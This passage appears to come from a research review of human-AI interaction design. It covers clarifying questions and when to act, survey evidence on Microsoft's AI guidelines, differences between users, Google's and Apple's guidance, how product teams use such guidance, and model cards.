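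Whether a programmer accepts a code suggestion is an imperfect measure of its value. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used data from 535 programmers to predict which suggestions they would accept. It found that a tool could hide a significant share of the suggestions programmers would have rejected, but also that rewarding acceptance can lead to worse suggestions. One plausible reason is that a short, obvious completion is easy to accept but saves little work.

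The value of asking is hard to measure for a similar reason. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that clarifying questions can make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has problems. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings could therefore overestimate how much the questions help. The burden on users is not obvious either, since one message can contain several questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which limits how much agents can interrupt users, counts the distinct requests in a message, not just the question marks.

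Some actions should be ruled out whatever their expected benefit. The plain rule would let a system read someone's medical records without permission if the expected benefit were large enough. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats permission as a fixed limit. Its framework first removes every action that the user has not authorised or that carries too high a risk of severe harm, then compares the rest. The system can still ask for permission. This limit matters particularly for agents, which share control of a task with the user.

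### When nobody can list the actions

LookOut offered one main service, so the probability that a user wanted it had a clear meaning. A chatbot asked to "sort out Friday's meeting" could cancel the meeting, move it or write to any of the participants in countless ways. No developer can list all these actions in advance or assign a value to each.

The value of acting also depends on the quality of what the system produces. In the lunch example, if a wanted draft is so clumsy that it is worth only 0.6, the threshold for acting without asking rises from 0.625 to 0.83 even though the user's needs haven't changed. Tang and colleagues argue more generally that a fixed threshold based only on the probability of need may lead to the wrong decision when the quality or risk of the action varies. They also count the chance to observe more and act later as part of the value of waiting, which is easy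 to leave out of a single set of four results.

Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by supplying the possible actions and questions themselves. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) instead had a language model generate them during the conversation. In the paper's test on ambiguous questions, the model wrote five guesses at what the user meant and weighted them by how well they fitted the conversation. It then drafted an answer and up to five clarifying questions, simulated the user's replies and scored the answers it could give afterwards. It asked a question only if the expected score, after a penalty for asking, was higher than the expected score for answering immediately.

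The method was also tested on simulated cooking tasks, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. With a few examples to learn from, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. An ordinary model, GPT-5.4-mini, asked for very few clarifications at higher reasoning settings, and its answers did not consistently improve.

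When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the method asked fewer questions. Even counting the corrections, it needed fewer clarifications than every other method in the comparison, which used a small Llama model. This fits the lunch example, where the system didn't need to ask because a mistake was easy to correct.

However, the five generated guesses may not include what the user meant, in which case the calculation gives no weight to the true meaning or to a question's ability to reveal it. The same language model proposes the guesses and scores the answers, so one misunderstanding can affect both. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method with simulated users and looked only one step ahead. Real users may answer vaguely, change their minds or fail to notice that a correction is needed, and any of these would alter the values the decision depends on.

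## Whether following the guidelines improves the user's experience

The 2019 validation did not establish whether users are better off when a product follows the guidelines. Li and colleagues addressed that question in 2023 by having people read about AI products instead of using them. Building two versions of a working AI product for every guideline would have been expensive, and a Wizard-of-Oz simulation could not easily have reproduced how such products adapt and fail.

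### Eighteen surveys about invented products

Li and colleagues ran a separate survey for each guideline, with 1,300 participants in total from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk. Each participant read two short descriptions of an office product, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it, and rated both. The products had the invented names Kelso and Ione, assigned at random. Randomizing the names was a sensible precaution, since several people preferred a product because they liked the name Kelso.

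In the survey for Guideline 1, "Make clear what the system can do", the product was presentation software with a coach that commented on rehearsals. The description of one version listed feedback on the user's speed, use of filler words such as "um" and any inappropriate words. The description of the other stated only that the product would "help you improve your presentation style." Both ended with the same sentence about performance, so each participant compared the two designs at a single level of AI performance. Some participants read that the product sometimes made mistakes but worked well most of the time, while the others read that it sometimes made mistakes and sometimes worked well.

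Participants rated each product on 13 seven-point scales covering feelings such as control and uncertainty, aspects of trust, and perceived quality. Li and colleagues report effect sizes as generalised eta-squared, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from following or breaking the guideline. They treat values below 0.02 as negligible, from 0.02 as small, from 0.13 as medium and from 0.26 as large.

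Two surveys failed because participants did not see the intended difference. In the survey on Guideline 2, which covers how well the system works, the two versions of a slide design tool differed by one word. One said "Here are designs you might like" and the other said "Here are designs you will like." Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 could not tell the versions apart, and another 20 noticed the word but did not take it as a hint about performance. The surveys therefore provide no evidence on Guideline 2. Ordinary users may learn just as little about performance from the music service's "we think you'll like", which counted as following this guideline in 2019.

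For Guideline 16, on conveying the consequences of user actions, one product showed a message when the user clicked Like or Dislike, and the other briefly changed the button's colour. But 47 of 62 participants pointed out that the colour change was also feedback, and 17 preferred it to the message.

### What the other 16 surveys found

Li and colleagues' 16 successful surveys had 1,043 participants who passed the attention checks, and 87% of them preferred the product that followed the guideline. The table gives the main effect sizes the paper reports for each survey.

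| Guideline | What the product that followed it did | Share who preferred it | Effects on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make clear what the system can do | Listed what the presentation coach comments on | 86% | Performance 0.02 |
| 3. Time services based on context | Held back email notifications while the user was busy | 81% | Control 0.16, productivity 0.15 |
| 4. Show contextually relevant information | Defined acronyms as the user's workplace uses them | 61% | All negligible |
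| 5. Match relevant social norms | Suggested new wording politely | 74% | Security 0.02 |
| 6. Mitigate social biases | Included women and people of colour in image searches for CEOs and doctors | 94% | Trust 0.30, productivity 0.30, performance 0.26 |
| 7. Support efficient invocation | Had a button for requesting slide layouts | 97% | Productivity 0.23, control 0.21 |
| 8. Support efficient dismissal | Had a button for hiding slide layouts | 92% | Control 0.23, productivity 0.19, usefulness 0.16 |
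| 9. Support efficient correction | Let users adjust a suggested layout | 93% | Control 0.32, trust 0.20, productivity 0.18 |
| 10. Scope services when in doubt | Offered several words when unsure what the user was typing | 94% | Control 0.20, performance 0.15, trust 0.09 |
| 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Offered an explanation for recommended charts | 98% | Performance 0.15, trust 0.14 |
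| 12. Remember recent interactions | Listed recent files when the user added an attachment | 87% | Usefulness 0.02 |
| 13. Learn from user behavior | Adapted slide layouts to the user's earlier choices | 82% | Usefulness 0.17 |
| 14. Update and adapt cautiously | Adapted part of a menu instead of all of it | 81% | Control 0.09, productivity 0.06 |
| 15. Encourage granular feedback | Let users give feedback on suggested charts | 91% | Small on nearly all ratings |
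| 17. Provide global controls | Let users mark certain contacts as important | 89% | Control 0.10, usefulness 0.06, trust 0.05 |
| 18. Notify users about changes | Announced changes to the way it sorted email | 90% | Security 0.04, control 0.03, trust 0.02 |

Guidelines 6 and 9 had the largest effects. Guideline 4 had a negligible effect, and Guidelines 1, 5 and 12 had very small ones. Li and colleagues warn against ranking the guidelines by effect size because each survey described a different feature. A search engine that finds no women among doctors is a much worse product than an email program that opens the ordinary file window, so the gap in ratings partly reflects how badly the product that broke the guideline behaved. Comparing Guidelines 7, 8, 9 and 13 is somewhat safer because all four surveys used the same slide layout feature. In those surveys, at least 92% of participants wanted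 to be able to summon, dismiss or adjust the layouts, but only 82% wanted the feature to learn their preferences.

Participants sometimes strongly preferred one product but rated it only slightly better than the other. Ninety per cent of participants chose the email program that announced changes, but they trusted it barely more than the other one. When two products are otherwise identical, most people will choose the one with the extra feature, even if the feature hardly changes their opinion of the product.

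### Why some people preferred the product that broke the rule

Participants disagreed most in the acronym survey. Twenty-six of 66 preferred a standard list from a popular dictionary to definitions from their own workplace. Eleven of them found the workplace definitions too limiting, and six worried about errors or trust. This objection is reasonable because a person who sees every possible meaning can more easily spot a wrong one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have made the feature sound more restrictive than they intended.

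Four people in the same survey objected on privacy grounds. Similar complaints came up about the program that held back notifications, which had to monitor whether the user was busy, and the one that remembered recent files. Li and colleagues suggest combining such features with Guideline 17, so that users can decide what the product monitors.

Some disagreements were matters of taste. The impolite writing assistant told users, "You made a mistake", and 13 of the 18 people who preferred it liked its tone. One said it sounded more confident, "which makes me trust it more than I trust myself", though nothing in the description suggested that the blunt assistant was more accurate. A similar misunderstanding helped the presentation coach that followed Guideline 1, because 12 people assumed that a more detailed description meant more detailed feedback. Both cases show why a product also needs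 to follow Guideline 2, and why the failure of that survey matters.

People also disagreed about what being in control means. On average, participants felt more in control if the email program decided when to show notifications. But five of the 13 people who rejected that program did so because they wanted to decide for themselves.

### Whether good design makes up for weak AI

Guidelines about errors ought to matter most when an AI makes many errors. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the effect of following a guideline differed between the two levels of AI performance. They tested 13 ratings in each of the 16 surveys, or 208 combinations. Six were statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the about ten expected by chance alone.

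The six results came from the surveys on Guidelines 11, 13 and 15. Only the two for Guideline 13 reached even a small effect size, at 0.03 each. Learning from the user's behaviour helped the product with weaker AI more, perhaps because participants expected that product to improve.

Good design could still compensate for a weak model despite the lack of interactions. Suppose people rate their trust in a product with strong AI at 5 if it follows a guideline and 4 if it breaks it, and their trust in a product with weak AI at 4.5 and 3.5. The guideline adds one point in both cases, so there is no interaction, but people trust the weak-AI product that follows the guideline more than the strong-AI product that breaks it. Li and colleagues combined the two performance levels when they reported their effect sizes, so those figures don't show whether this happened.

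The descriptions of performance also differed by only a few words in one general sentence, and Li and colleagues concede that reading this sentence does not reproduce the frustration of using a poor product. They suggest that other researchers leave out the performance variable until there is a better way to convey it.

Even if design did compensate for weak AI in people's ratings, that would not always be desirable. In the survey on Guideline 11, participants trusted the product more when they were told that an explanation was available, even though they never saw one. The increase was negligibly larger for the product with weaker AI. People ought to trust an AI less if it makes more mistakes, so a feature that raises trust regardless of accuracy could encourage them to accept wrong answers. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about over-reliance.

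### Who gained and who was left out

Averages can hide groups of users who gain nothing. Anderson, Noa Guevara and colleagues, in *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles*, reanalysed the answers of 1,016 of the same participants. These people had also completed a questionnaire about five aspects of how they approach technology:

- how willing they are to take risks
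- how confident they are with computers
- whether they use technology to finish a task or for enjoyment
- whether they gather a lot of information before acting
- whether they learn step by step or by tinkering

For each aspect, Anderson and colleagues split the participants in every survey into two groups at the median and checked whether each group rated the rule-following product higher. Ten ratings in each of 16 surveys gave 160 cases to check. When they split participants by attitude to risk, both groups rated the rule-following product higher in 75 cases, only the risk-tolerant group did in 27, only the risk-averse group did in 13, and neither did in 44. In the remaining case, the risk-tolerant group rated it lower.

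Guidelines 6, 7, 8, 9 and 15 produced the most gains for both risk-averse and risk-tolerant participants, and Guidelines 1, 4, 5, 12 and 13 produced the fewest. Guidelines 3, 13 and 18 mainly helped risk-tolerant participants. For example, with the program that held back notifications, risk-tolerant participants gave better ratings on nine of the ten scales, but risk-averse participants did so on only four. Eight of the 31 risk-averse participants mentioned risks to their work or privacy, compared with four of the 37 risk-tolerant participants.

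Anderson and colleagues attribute this pattern to personal data, since risk-averse people rarely gained from the five products that learned from the user's own behaviour, files or email. This explanation fits the comments well. They also suggest that the most widely helpful guidelines were those that gave users more control, which is less convincing. Guideline 6 is about stereotypes and only loosely about control, and Guideline 17 had small effects even though it is explicitly about control.

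Following a guideline usually left the two groups with similar opinions of the product. Anderson and colleagues found no significant difference in 129 of the 160 cases. In the other 31, the risk-averse group was less satisfied in 28 and more satisfied in three. Of those 28 cases, nine involved the acronym feature, six the notices about changes to email sorting, five the personalised slide layouts, four the partly changing menu, and four the adjustable layouts and chart explanations. But most groups had only about 30 people, so the surveys could easily have missed moderate differences.

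Risk-averse and risk-tolerant participants sometimes liked a product for different reasons. Both groups were less suspicious of the slide software when it let them hide suggestions. Eight of the 26 risk-averse participants said they wanted control over the quality of their work, while nine of the 35 risk-tolerant participants mentioned annoyance or frustration. A designer who interviewed only the risk-tolerant group might add a button to hide suggestions without learning that other users worried about how the suggestions would affect their slides.

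Who gained also depended on which trait the analysis used. The slide software that learned users' preferences helped risk-tolerant people most, but it also helped people who use technology mainly to get a task done, which a product team would miss if it looked only at attitudes to risk. Thirteen of the 28 task-focused participants mentioned efficiency or saving time, compared with five of the 29 who use technology for enjoyment.

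Testing each group separately exaggerates some contrasts between groups. When the email program announced changes to its sorting, risk-tolerant people felt significantly more certain (p = 0.036) and risk-averse people did not (p = 0.094). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the guideline had no effect, and 0.05 is the usual cut-off for significance. The two results are similar even though they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, so they are weak evidence that the groups reacted differently. The analysis also involved about 1,600 tests, and the main results do not correct for that number. Any single result might therefore be due to chance, but the overall pattern of gains is far too strong for chance to explain.

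*Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis of the same data, avoids part of this problem by comparing the two groups with each other. It found 33 disparities related to risk, and risk-averse people gave the lower ratings in 30 of them. Some of these gaps had little to do with whether the product followed the guideline. In the acronym survey, risk-averse participants felt 1.3 points less certain than the others on the seven-point scale when the product broke the guideline by using a standard dictionary, and 1.7 points less certain when it followed the guideline by using workplace definitions.

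These traits also vary with gender and age. About half of the women and a third of the men had at least three of the five traits, such as low confidence with computers, that Anderson and colleagues associate with more cautious users. The researchers argue that the traits are more useful to designers than demographic results. Knowing that some users fear losing track of their email suggests a remedy, while knowing only that women gained less from a feature does not.

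### Reading about a product and using one

Li and colleagues note that answers to such surveys have predicted behaviour in other fields, but nobody had yet shown this for interaction with a computer. Many of a feature's drawbacks are not apparent from a description. A list of possible words sounds helpful, but a writer who has to choose from one in every sentence may come to hate it. The researchers dropped a question about ease of use because participants in the pilot studies could not judge it from a text. Participants were also fairly enthusiastic about AI, and 82% were in favour of developing it.

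In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants expected to perform better when a system was labelled as AI, but their ratings after the task were no different from those for the unlabelled system. The experiment varied a label and not a design guideline, so it doesn't contradict the surveys. It does show why ratings based on a description need to be checked against ratings from use.

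None of the products in the surveys was open-ended either. Their AI features sorted email, chose images, completed words or suggested layouts and charts, and the researchers could describe the relevant behaviour in a sentence or two. Describing a chatbot's behaviour is much harder because it can write almost anything. Following Guideline 9 is also a different problem for a chatbot. A user can see at a glance that a slide layout is wrong and move a picture, but finding a false statement in a ten-page report may take longer than correcting it.

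The descriptions also told every participant that the product made mistakes, which real users have to discover for themselves. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) compared two working assistants, based on language models, that gave people instructions for using software. Participants had difficulty following the instructions, and some blamed themselves for the assistant's faults. An easy way to correct the AI would be of little use to someone who thinks the mistake was theirs.

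*Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a study by Mueller and colleagues in which information about the user significantly increased satisfaction with a language model's output. This is consistent with the survey's finding on Guideline 13, but satisfaction with personalised output does not show that the output was more accurate.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) comes closer to the kind of test that the surveys replaced. Participants planned tasks with two working prototypes with similar interfaces, and the researchers compared efficiency, effort and success, which cannot be measured using written descriptions. Both prototypes accepted feedback and edits, but only one let users direct their feedback at a target or make high-level changes to the plan's structure. The experiment therefore compares two ways of following Guidelines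 9 and 15, which is probably more useful to designers than testing whether to allow corrections at all.

For Guideline 11, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) placed explanations directly beside changes to program code, where its 34 participants could read them, unlike the people in Li and colleagues' survey. It measured trust with a seven-item questionnaire. A higher score would mean that explanations make programmers more trusting, which is an improvement only if the AI's advice deserves that trust.

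## Google's and Apple's guidance, and how product teams use it

Google and Apple published guidance on AI products in May and June 2019, within weeks of Microsoft's 18 guidelines. Google's is a handbook with advice that starts before a team has decided to use AI, while Apple's is a set of interface rules for app developers. Researchers have since interviewed product teams about how they use such guidance. Neither the 2019 validation nor the later surveys of users examined this.

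### Google's People + AI Guidebook

Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) is the work of the company's People + AI Research team, which drew on academic research and the experience of more than a hundred people at Google and elsewhere. Its six chapters roughly follow the order in which a team develops a product:

- **User Needs + Defining Success:** find a need that AI could meet and decide what the system should optimise
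- **Data Collection + Evaluation:** decide what data the need calls for, obtain it and tune the model
- **Mental Models:** introduce users to the system and prepare them for changes in it
- **Explainability + Trust:** help users judge when to rely on the system
- **Feedback + Control:** collect users' reactions and decide how much they control
- **Errors + Graceful Failure:** find out where errors come from and give users a way to carry on

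The first two chapters have few counterparts among Microsoft's 18 guidelines, which apply to a product that already contains AI. Google asks teams to check first whether they need AI. AI suits tasks such as recommending different films to different people, but a simple rule may be better if predictability matters or if people don't want the task automated. For example, a clinic could text every patient two days before an appointment, so patients would know when to expect the message.

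Google released a second edition of the PAIR Guidebook in May 2021. *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, Google's tutorial for the new edition, reports that more than 250,000 people had used the first. In the new edition, readers could look up advice under seven questions, such as how to explain an AI system to users. Google also added case studies, exercises, a workshop kit and a collection of design patterns, which are short recommendations with examples.

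Many of Google's examples pair a recommended design with one to avoid. In Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a running app detects that the user is in position for a scheduled run. The recommended version asks whether to start the timer, and the version to avoid starts it without asking. By Horvitz's calculation, starting it without asking could still be the better choice if the app is nearly certain the user wants it started and a mistaken start is easy to cancel.

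Later additions concern generative AI. At Google's 2024 developer conference, the session *People-centered AI* presented advice on generative products from a "recently updated" guidebook. In *AI UX Design Patterns*, a newsletter article for designers, Niki reports that the chapter on user needs now covers fact-checking and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) lists five principles from the guidebook, covering user autonomy, real-world behaviour, safety, feedback and the parts of work and play that people enjoy. Under the autonomy principle, teams should consider how much effort it takes to steer the AI. Rewriting a prompt six times takes far more effort than choosing from a list of films. The principle on real-world behaviour includes a warning that people may use a product for tasks its developers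 did not expect, which is much more likely with a chatbot than with a spam filter.

### Apple's rules for inputs and outputs

Apple's advice on machine learning is part of its *Human Interface Guidelines*, a design manual for app developers. Apple describes the problem much as Microsoft does: a designer can't specify a reaction to each of a fixed set of situations, and instead has to teach the app how to interpret data and respond.

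The 2019 version has two parts. The part on inputs covers four ways an app learns from people. A user gives explicit feedback by tapping "dislike" and implicit feedback by abandoning a film after ten minutes. Calibration adjusts a system to one person at the start, such as when a phone scans its owner's face. A correction fixes a result the system got wrong. The part on outputs covers mistakes, multiple options, confidence, limitations and attribution, which means telling people what a result is based on.

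Apple has since added a separate page on generative AI, and its October 2026 index lists both pages. In a 2025 talk about building features on its language model, Apple covered prompts, safety and testing, and referred developers to both pages. Apple still tells developers to consult the older page before they build a feature with their own model.

### How the emphasis differs

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, compared the first versions of all three sets.

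| | Microsoft | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of guidelines | 18 | 113 | 59 |
| Arrangement | When each rule matters to the user | Topics for the developer to keep in mind | Inputs and outputs |
| Published basis | A documented process and a study with practitioners | Experience of product teams, with academic references | No references or data |
| Relative emphasis | Mental models | Training data and training process | Error prevention, calibration, confidence and multiple options |

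Wright and colleagues wrote the guidelines on cards and grouped similar ones together, producing a single structure of 194 statements in 12 categories. The categories fall into four groups: initial considerations, the model, deployment and the interface. Feedback and personalisation form the largest category, with 32 statements. Fairness has only seven, many of which the researchers call vague.

These numbers aren't quite consistent. The three sets contain 190 guidelines, yet 194 statements remained after the researchers excluded some that made no sense out of context. They may have split some guidelines, but they don't mention doing so, and their category counts add up to only 176. The comparison is still useful for identifying large differences.

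Wright and colleagues measured emphasis by calculating the share of each company's guidelines in each category. Seven of Microsoft's guidelines, nearly 40%, were in the mental models category. Microsoft's list is so short that moving one guideline to another category changes a category's share by more than five percentage points, and some of the placements are debatable. They placed "Make clear why the system did what it did" under mental models even though there is a category for explainability, and placed "Show contextually relevant information", which is mainly about relevance, under explainability.

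Google's emphasis on data and training is a more reliable finding, because Microsoft and Apple had little or nothing on either. Wright and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because Google's engineers wrote about models, while Microsoft's researchers wrote about subjects that academics had already studied. Another, simpler explanation for Microsoft is that Amershi and colleagues deliberately removed rules that an evaluator could not check in the interface, and a rule about training data would rarely pass that test.

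Only Apple covers calibration, with six guidelines that include not asking people to calibrate a system more than once and letting them cancel at any time. These are small courtesies, but a team using only Microsoft's list could miss them, because Guideline 13 recommends learning from users but doesn't cover how to ask them for calibration data such as a face scan.

### One wrong suggestion under three sets of guidance

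Suppose someone watches a horror film because a friend chose it, and their film app then fills its first row of suggestions with horror. Guidance from each of the three companies would help a designer improve the app by drawing attention to a different part of the problem.

A designer using Microsoft's guidelines would focus on what the viewer can see and do. The viewer should be able to ignore the row easily (Guideline 8), edit it (Guideline 9), find out why it appeared (Guideline 11), react to a single film (Guideline 15) and see what that reaction will change (Guideline 16). Guideline 14 also addresses the cause, since a system that adapted cautiously would not have replaced the whole row after one viewing.

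Apple's guidance would do more to limit the effect of a wrong guess before the viewer complains. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* quotes Apple's advice to "prefer diverse options", balancing accuracy against variety where possible. A row with three horror films, two comedies and a documentary leaves the viewer something to watch even if the main guess is wrong. Apple also warns against letting implicit feedback reduce people's opportunities to explore, which is what happened after the evening with the friend. For viewers who want to correct the app, Apple recommends familiar, easy ways to do so.

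A team using Google's guidebook would first identify the type of error. Google's tutorial gives four examples of suggestions in a film app that a viewer might reject in the same way, though each needs a different remedy. A film the viewer has already seen may fit their taste but isn't much use. A film they saw and disliked, or one in a genre they don't usually enjoy, is probably an error from their point of view. A film the app no longer carries is clearly a system fault.

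The team would then look for the cause. Google PAIR uses the term "miscalibrated input" when a system gives too much weight to one action, such as when a music app endlessly recommends an artist after a single search. The horror row fits this description, but it could also result from thrillers mislabelled as horror or from a poorly tuned model. Google therefore plans for the error when it chooses the data. In the tutorial, the team records whether viewers accept a suggestion, whether they finish the film and why they reject one. The reason matters because "I've seen it" and "I hate horror" should change later suggestions differently. After a viewer gives feedback, the app should acknowledge it and, if possible, explain how it will respond.

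Google also considers errors that nobody notices. For example, a viewer can't complain that a list of recommendations left out a film they would have loved. Feedback buttons won't reveal such errors, so Google PAIR recommends a separate quality assurance process to find them. This is probably its most useful addition to the other two sets of guidelines, since much of their advice on errors depends on the user noticing them.

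The tutorial's design is less convincing in two places. The app explains a suggestion by showing the three most popular reviews of the film and highlighting the words that made them count as positive. This shows viewers why other people liked the film, but not why the app picked it for them. The app also shows its confidence by putting the most likely suggestions first, but viewers may not realise that the order expresses confidence. In Li and colleagues' survey on Guideline 2, most participants did not take even the words "you might like" as a hint about performance.

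Feedback is also a weak remedy when the harm is immediate. In one of Google's examples, a travel app recommends "fun vacation activities" to someone who has booked a trip to a family funeral. Google proposes letting the user give feedback. That may help the next traveller, but a better design would not guess a trip's purpose without good evidence.

### What teams do with the guidebook

Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, interviewed 31 people who had used Google's guidebook. The interviewees came from 23 teams in 14 organisations, and 16 of them worked at Google. Most were designers, user researchers or product managers. The interviewers asked them to describe a recent time they had used the guidebook and to share any materials they had made with it.

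People also used the guidebook to teach, though the researchers had expected to hear mainly about design decisions. One designer presented its lessons to 60 to 80 colleagues, and a few people built internal courses around its chapters. Seven interviewees who had never worked with AI used it to educate themselves. Others valued its vocabulary because colleagues had been using the same term for different things.

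The guidebook also helped them win arguments. A product manager said that without written principles, a discussion about a feature could come down to personal preference. One user researcher was glad to have the guidebook to cite as well when data scientists asked how far the findings of an interview study could be generalised. The guidebook refers to academic work, but Google had published no test of its recommendations comparable to Microsoft's, so a team that accepts a recommendation because it appears there is partly relying on Google's reputation. That is reasonable when choosing between two button designs, but relying on reputation is a poor way to determine whether users understand a medical prediction.

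Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, often using Google's as a benchmark. They wanted examples from their own field. A designer of diagnostic software found medicine in general too broad and asked for examples from medical imaging. Another designer said an uncertain voice assistant should repeat what it has heard, while a chatbot should offer several options. This supports Amershi and colleagues' expectation that a general list would need specialised additions.

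Practitioners referred most often to the chapter on explainability and trust and least often to the one on data, the subject that most distinguishes Google's guidance from the other two sets. Most said they did not need the advice on data because they worked with models that others had already trained. Only three of the 20 interviewees who were not in lead roles had helped collect the initial training data. Engineers and data scientists might well use the data chapter more, but Yildirim and colleagues were unable to recruit any.

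Interviewees used "trust" to describe several different problems. Some meant that users did not understand what a product could do, others that users understood the product but did not believe it, and a few that the product gave biased or incorrect results. These problems need different solutions. Better explanations may help with the first, but for the last, developers should fix the results before they try to make anyone trust them.

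Interviewees generally thought the guidebook had improved their products, but several found this hard to measure. Their usual measures included adoption, satisfaction and the share of tasks users completed, any of which could change for other reasons. Everyone in the study had already chosen to use the guidebook, Google funded the research, and two of the researchers had worked on the guidebook, though they did not conduct the interviews. The study is therefore weak evidence that the guidebook worked, but it is more informative about how people used it and what they found missing.

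The product teams most wanted help with finding the right problem. One product manager described a data science team tasked with predicting when a search had finished loading all its results. User research then showed that people cared only about the first three. The team had been optimising a prediction that users didn't need, and improving the interface would not have helped.

Google's first chapter does address this, and several teams used it. In one workshop, members of a medical diagnosis team separately wrote down who their product was for, what it would do and why that was valuable. They saw that their answers differed and could resolve the disagreement before going further. But interviewees wanted help even earlier, when they did not yet know what AI could do for their product. Some also had little say in whether to use AI. One designer said that many projects arrived with machine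 learning already "pre-baked", leaving no opportunity to ask whether it was needed. These complaints support other researchers' earlier argument that AI guidelines mostly help late in the design process.

A few teams filled the gap themselves. A designer of business software worked with data scientists to list four things AI could do: discover, recommend, predict and automate, with examples of the value each might bring. A user researcher made a similar list and reported that colleagues who used to suggest ideas at random began working through the capabilities one by one. Several teams also started with both users' needs and the models or data the team already had, and looked for matches between them. This departs from the usual design process, which starts with the user, but it avoids spending weeks on ideas that nobody can build.

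### Why designers and engineers share unfinished details

*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* examined the same work from the perspectives of both designers and engineers. Subramonyam and colleagues first collected 280 recommendations from Microsoft, Google, Apple and other industry sources, and reduced them to 249 by combining or removing similar ones. Of these, 89 concerned users' mental models, 65 the interface, 61 the AI model and 34 the training data. The recommendations covered what teams should achieve, but not how designers and engineers should work together to achieve it.

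The researchers then interviewed 21 professionals in 14 organisations, including engineers, data scientists, designers and managers. Designers and AI teams usually handed each other finished specifications, and interviewees described failures in both directions. One AI team designed a detailed set of tags for media content, then asked a designer where to put them on the screen. The tags meant little to users, so the team had to retrain the model. An engineer who received a finished design document called it "garbage" because it did not reflect how the system could be built.

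Designers were also missing from decisions that affected users. One designer had to ask to join the session where experts labelled training data, although those labels would shape the information the product gave people. A manager described engineers who became absorbed in detecting guns in videos when the product needed something else.

The teams that *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* describes as successful got around these problems with "leaky abstractions". An abstraction is a simplified account of a system that hides its inner workings, such as a screen design that doesn't show how the software produces each result. It leaks when some of the hidden detail shows through. Engineers usually try to prevent leaks, but these teams deliberately let some of the detail through.

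For a feature that explained restaurant recommendations, a data scientist wrote out the model's equations and showed the designer how it weighted past orders, favourite restaurants and items in the shopping cart. They could then discuss what they still needed to learn from users. An engineer added notes to a screen design showing which part of the software each step would call and what result would come back. Designers also gave engineers raw data from user research, and one engineer preferred rough storyboards to polished designs because the storyboards conveyed the intended experience without specifying how to build it.

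Early sharing can also change what a team decides to make. One designer asked for a system that recognised ten facial expressions. In testing, the model handled seven well and struggled with three, but it could recognise two others that nobody had requested. The engineers suggested replacing the three with those two. If the designer had finished the interface first, the team would have discovered the problem only after building screens around the three expressions.

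This way of working takes time. An AI researcher complained that designers objected to joining projects late but were too busy to join them early. A manager said a company could not put all its research on hold until somebody found a human need for it. Sharing users' data may also require a long privacy review. Subramonyam and colleagues did not compare products from teams that did and didn't share details, so the interviews show why people adopted the practice but not how much it improved the products.

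Teams that buy AI from another company have less detail to share. One manager who used another company's service had to read its raw output files and rewrite the labels in terms that users would understand. A team building on another company's language model is probably in a similar position, since it may never see the training data. But it does control the prompts, and Apple advises developers to start with prompts when a feature uses Apple's ready-made models. A designer can read and edit a prompt without knowing how to train a model, which gives them more direct influence over the system's behaviour than most of Yildirim and colleagues' interviewees had. But they can't tell from the prompt how often the model fails to follow it, so they still need test results from the engineers or have to try many examples themselves.

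## What model cards and system cards record

A team that builds on another developer's model depends on that developer's documentation. Under Microsoft's Guideline 2, for example, designers should tell users how well a system works, which requires performance figures. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish these figures with each trained model, in a model card of one or two pages.

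At the time, people often discovered a model's faults only after its release. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to look for such differences in error rates themselves and publish them. As precedents, they cited the datasheets that electronics manufacturers issue on how each component performs under test, and the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement, introduced in 1998, that clinical trial results be broken down by age, race and gender.

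### The nine sections

The paper includes a complete card for a smile detector, a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into smiling and not smiling.

| Section | What the developer records | Smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people; unsuitable for detecting emotions |
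| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Gender and age tested; skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, cut-offs, uncertainty | Four error rates at a cut-off of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested the model on, and why | Test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
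| Training data | The same for the data the model learned from, if possible | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by gender and age |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | The people shown are public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests needed | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

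A model card's section on intended use can keep a designer from choosing the wrong model. The smile detector does not measure whether someone is happy, because the people who labelled the photographs judged smiles by appearance. A designer hoping to measure customers' moods with a shop camera would learn this from one line of the card.

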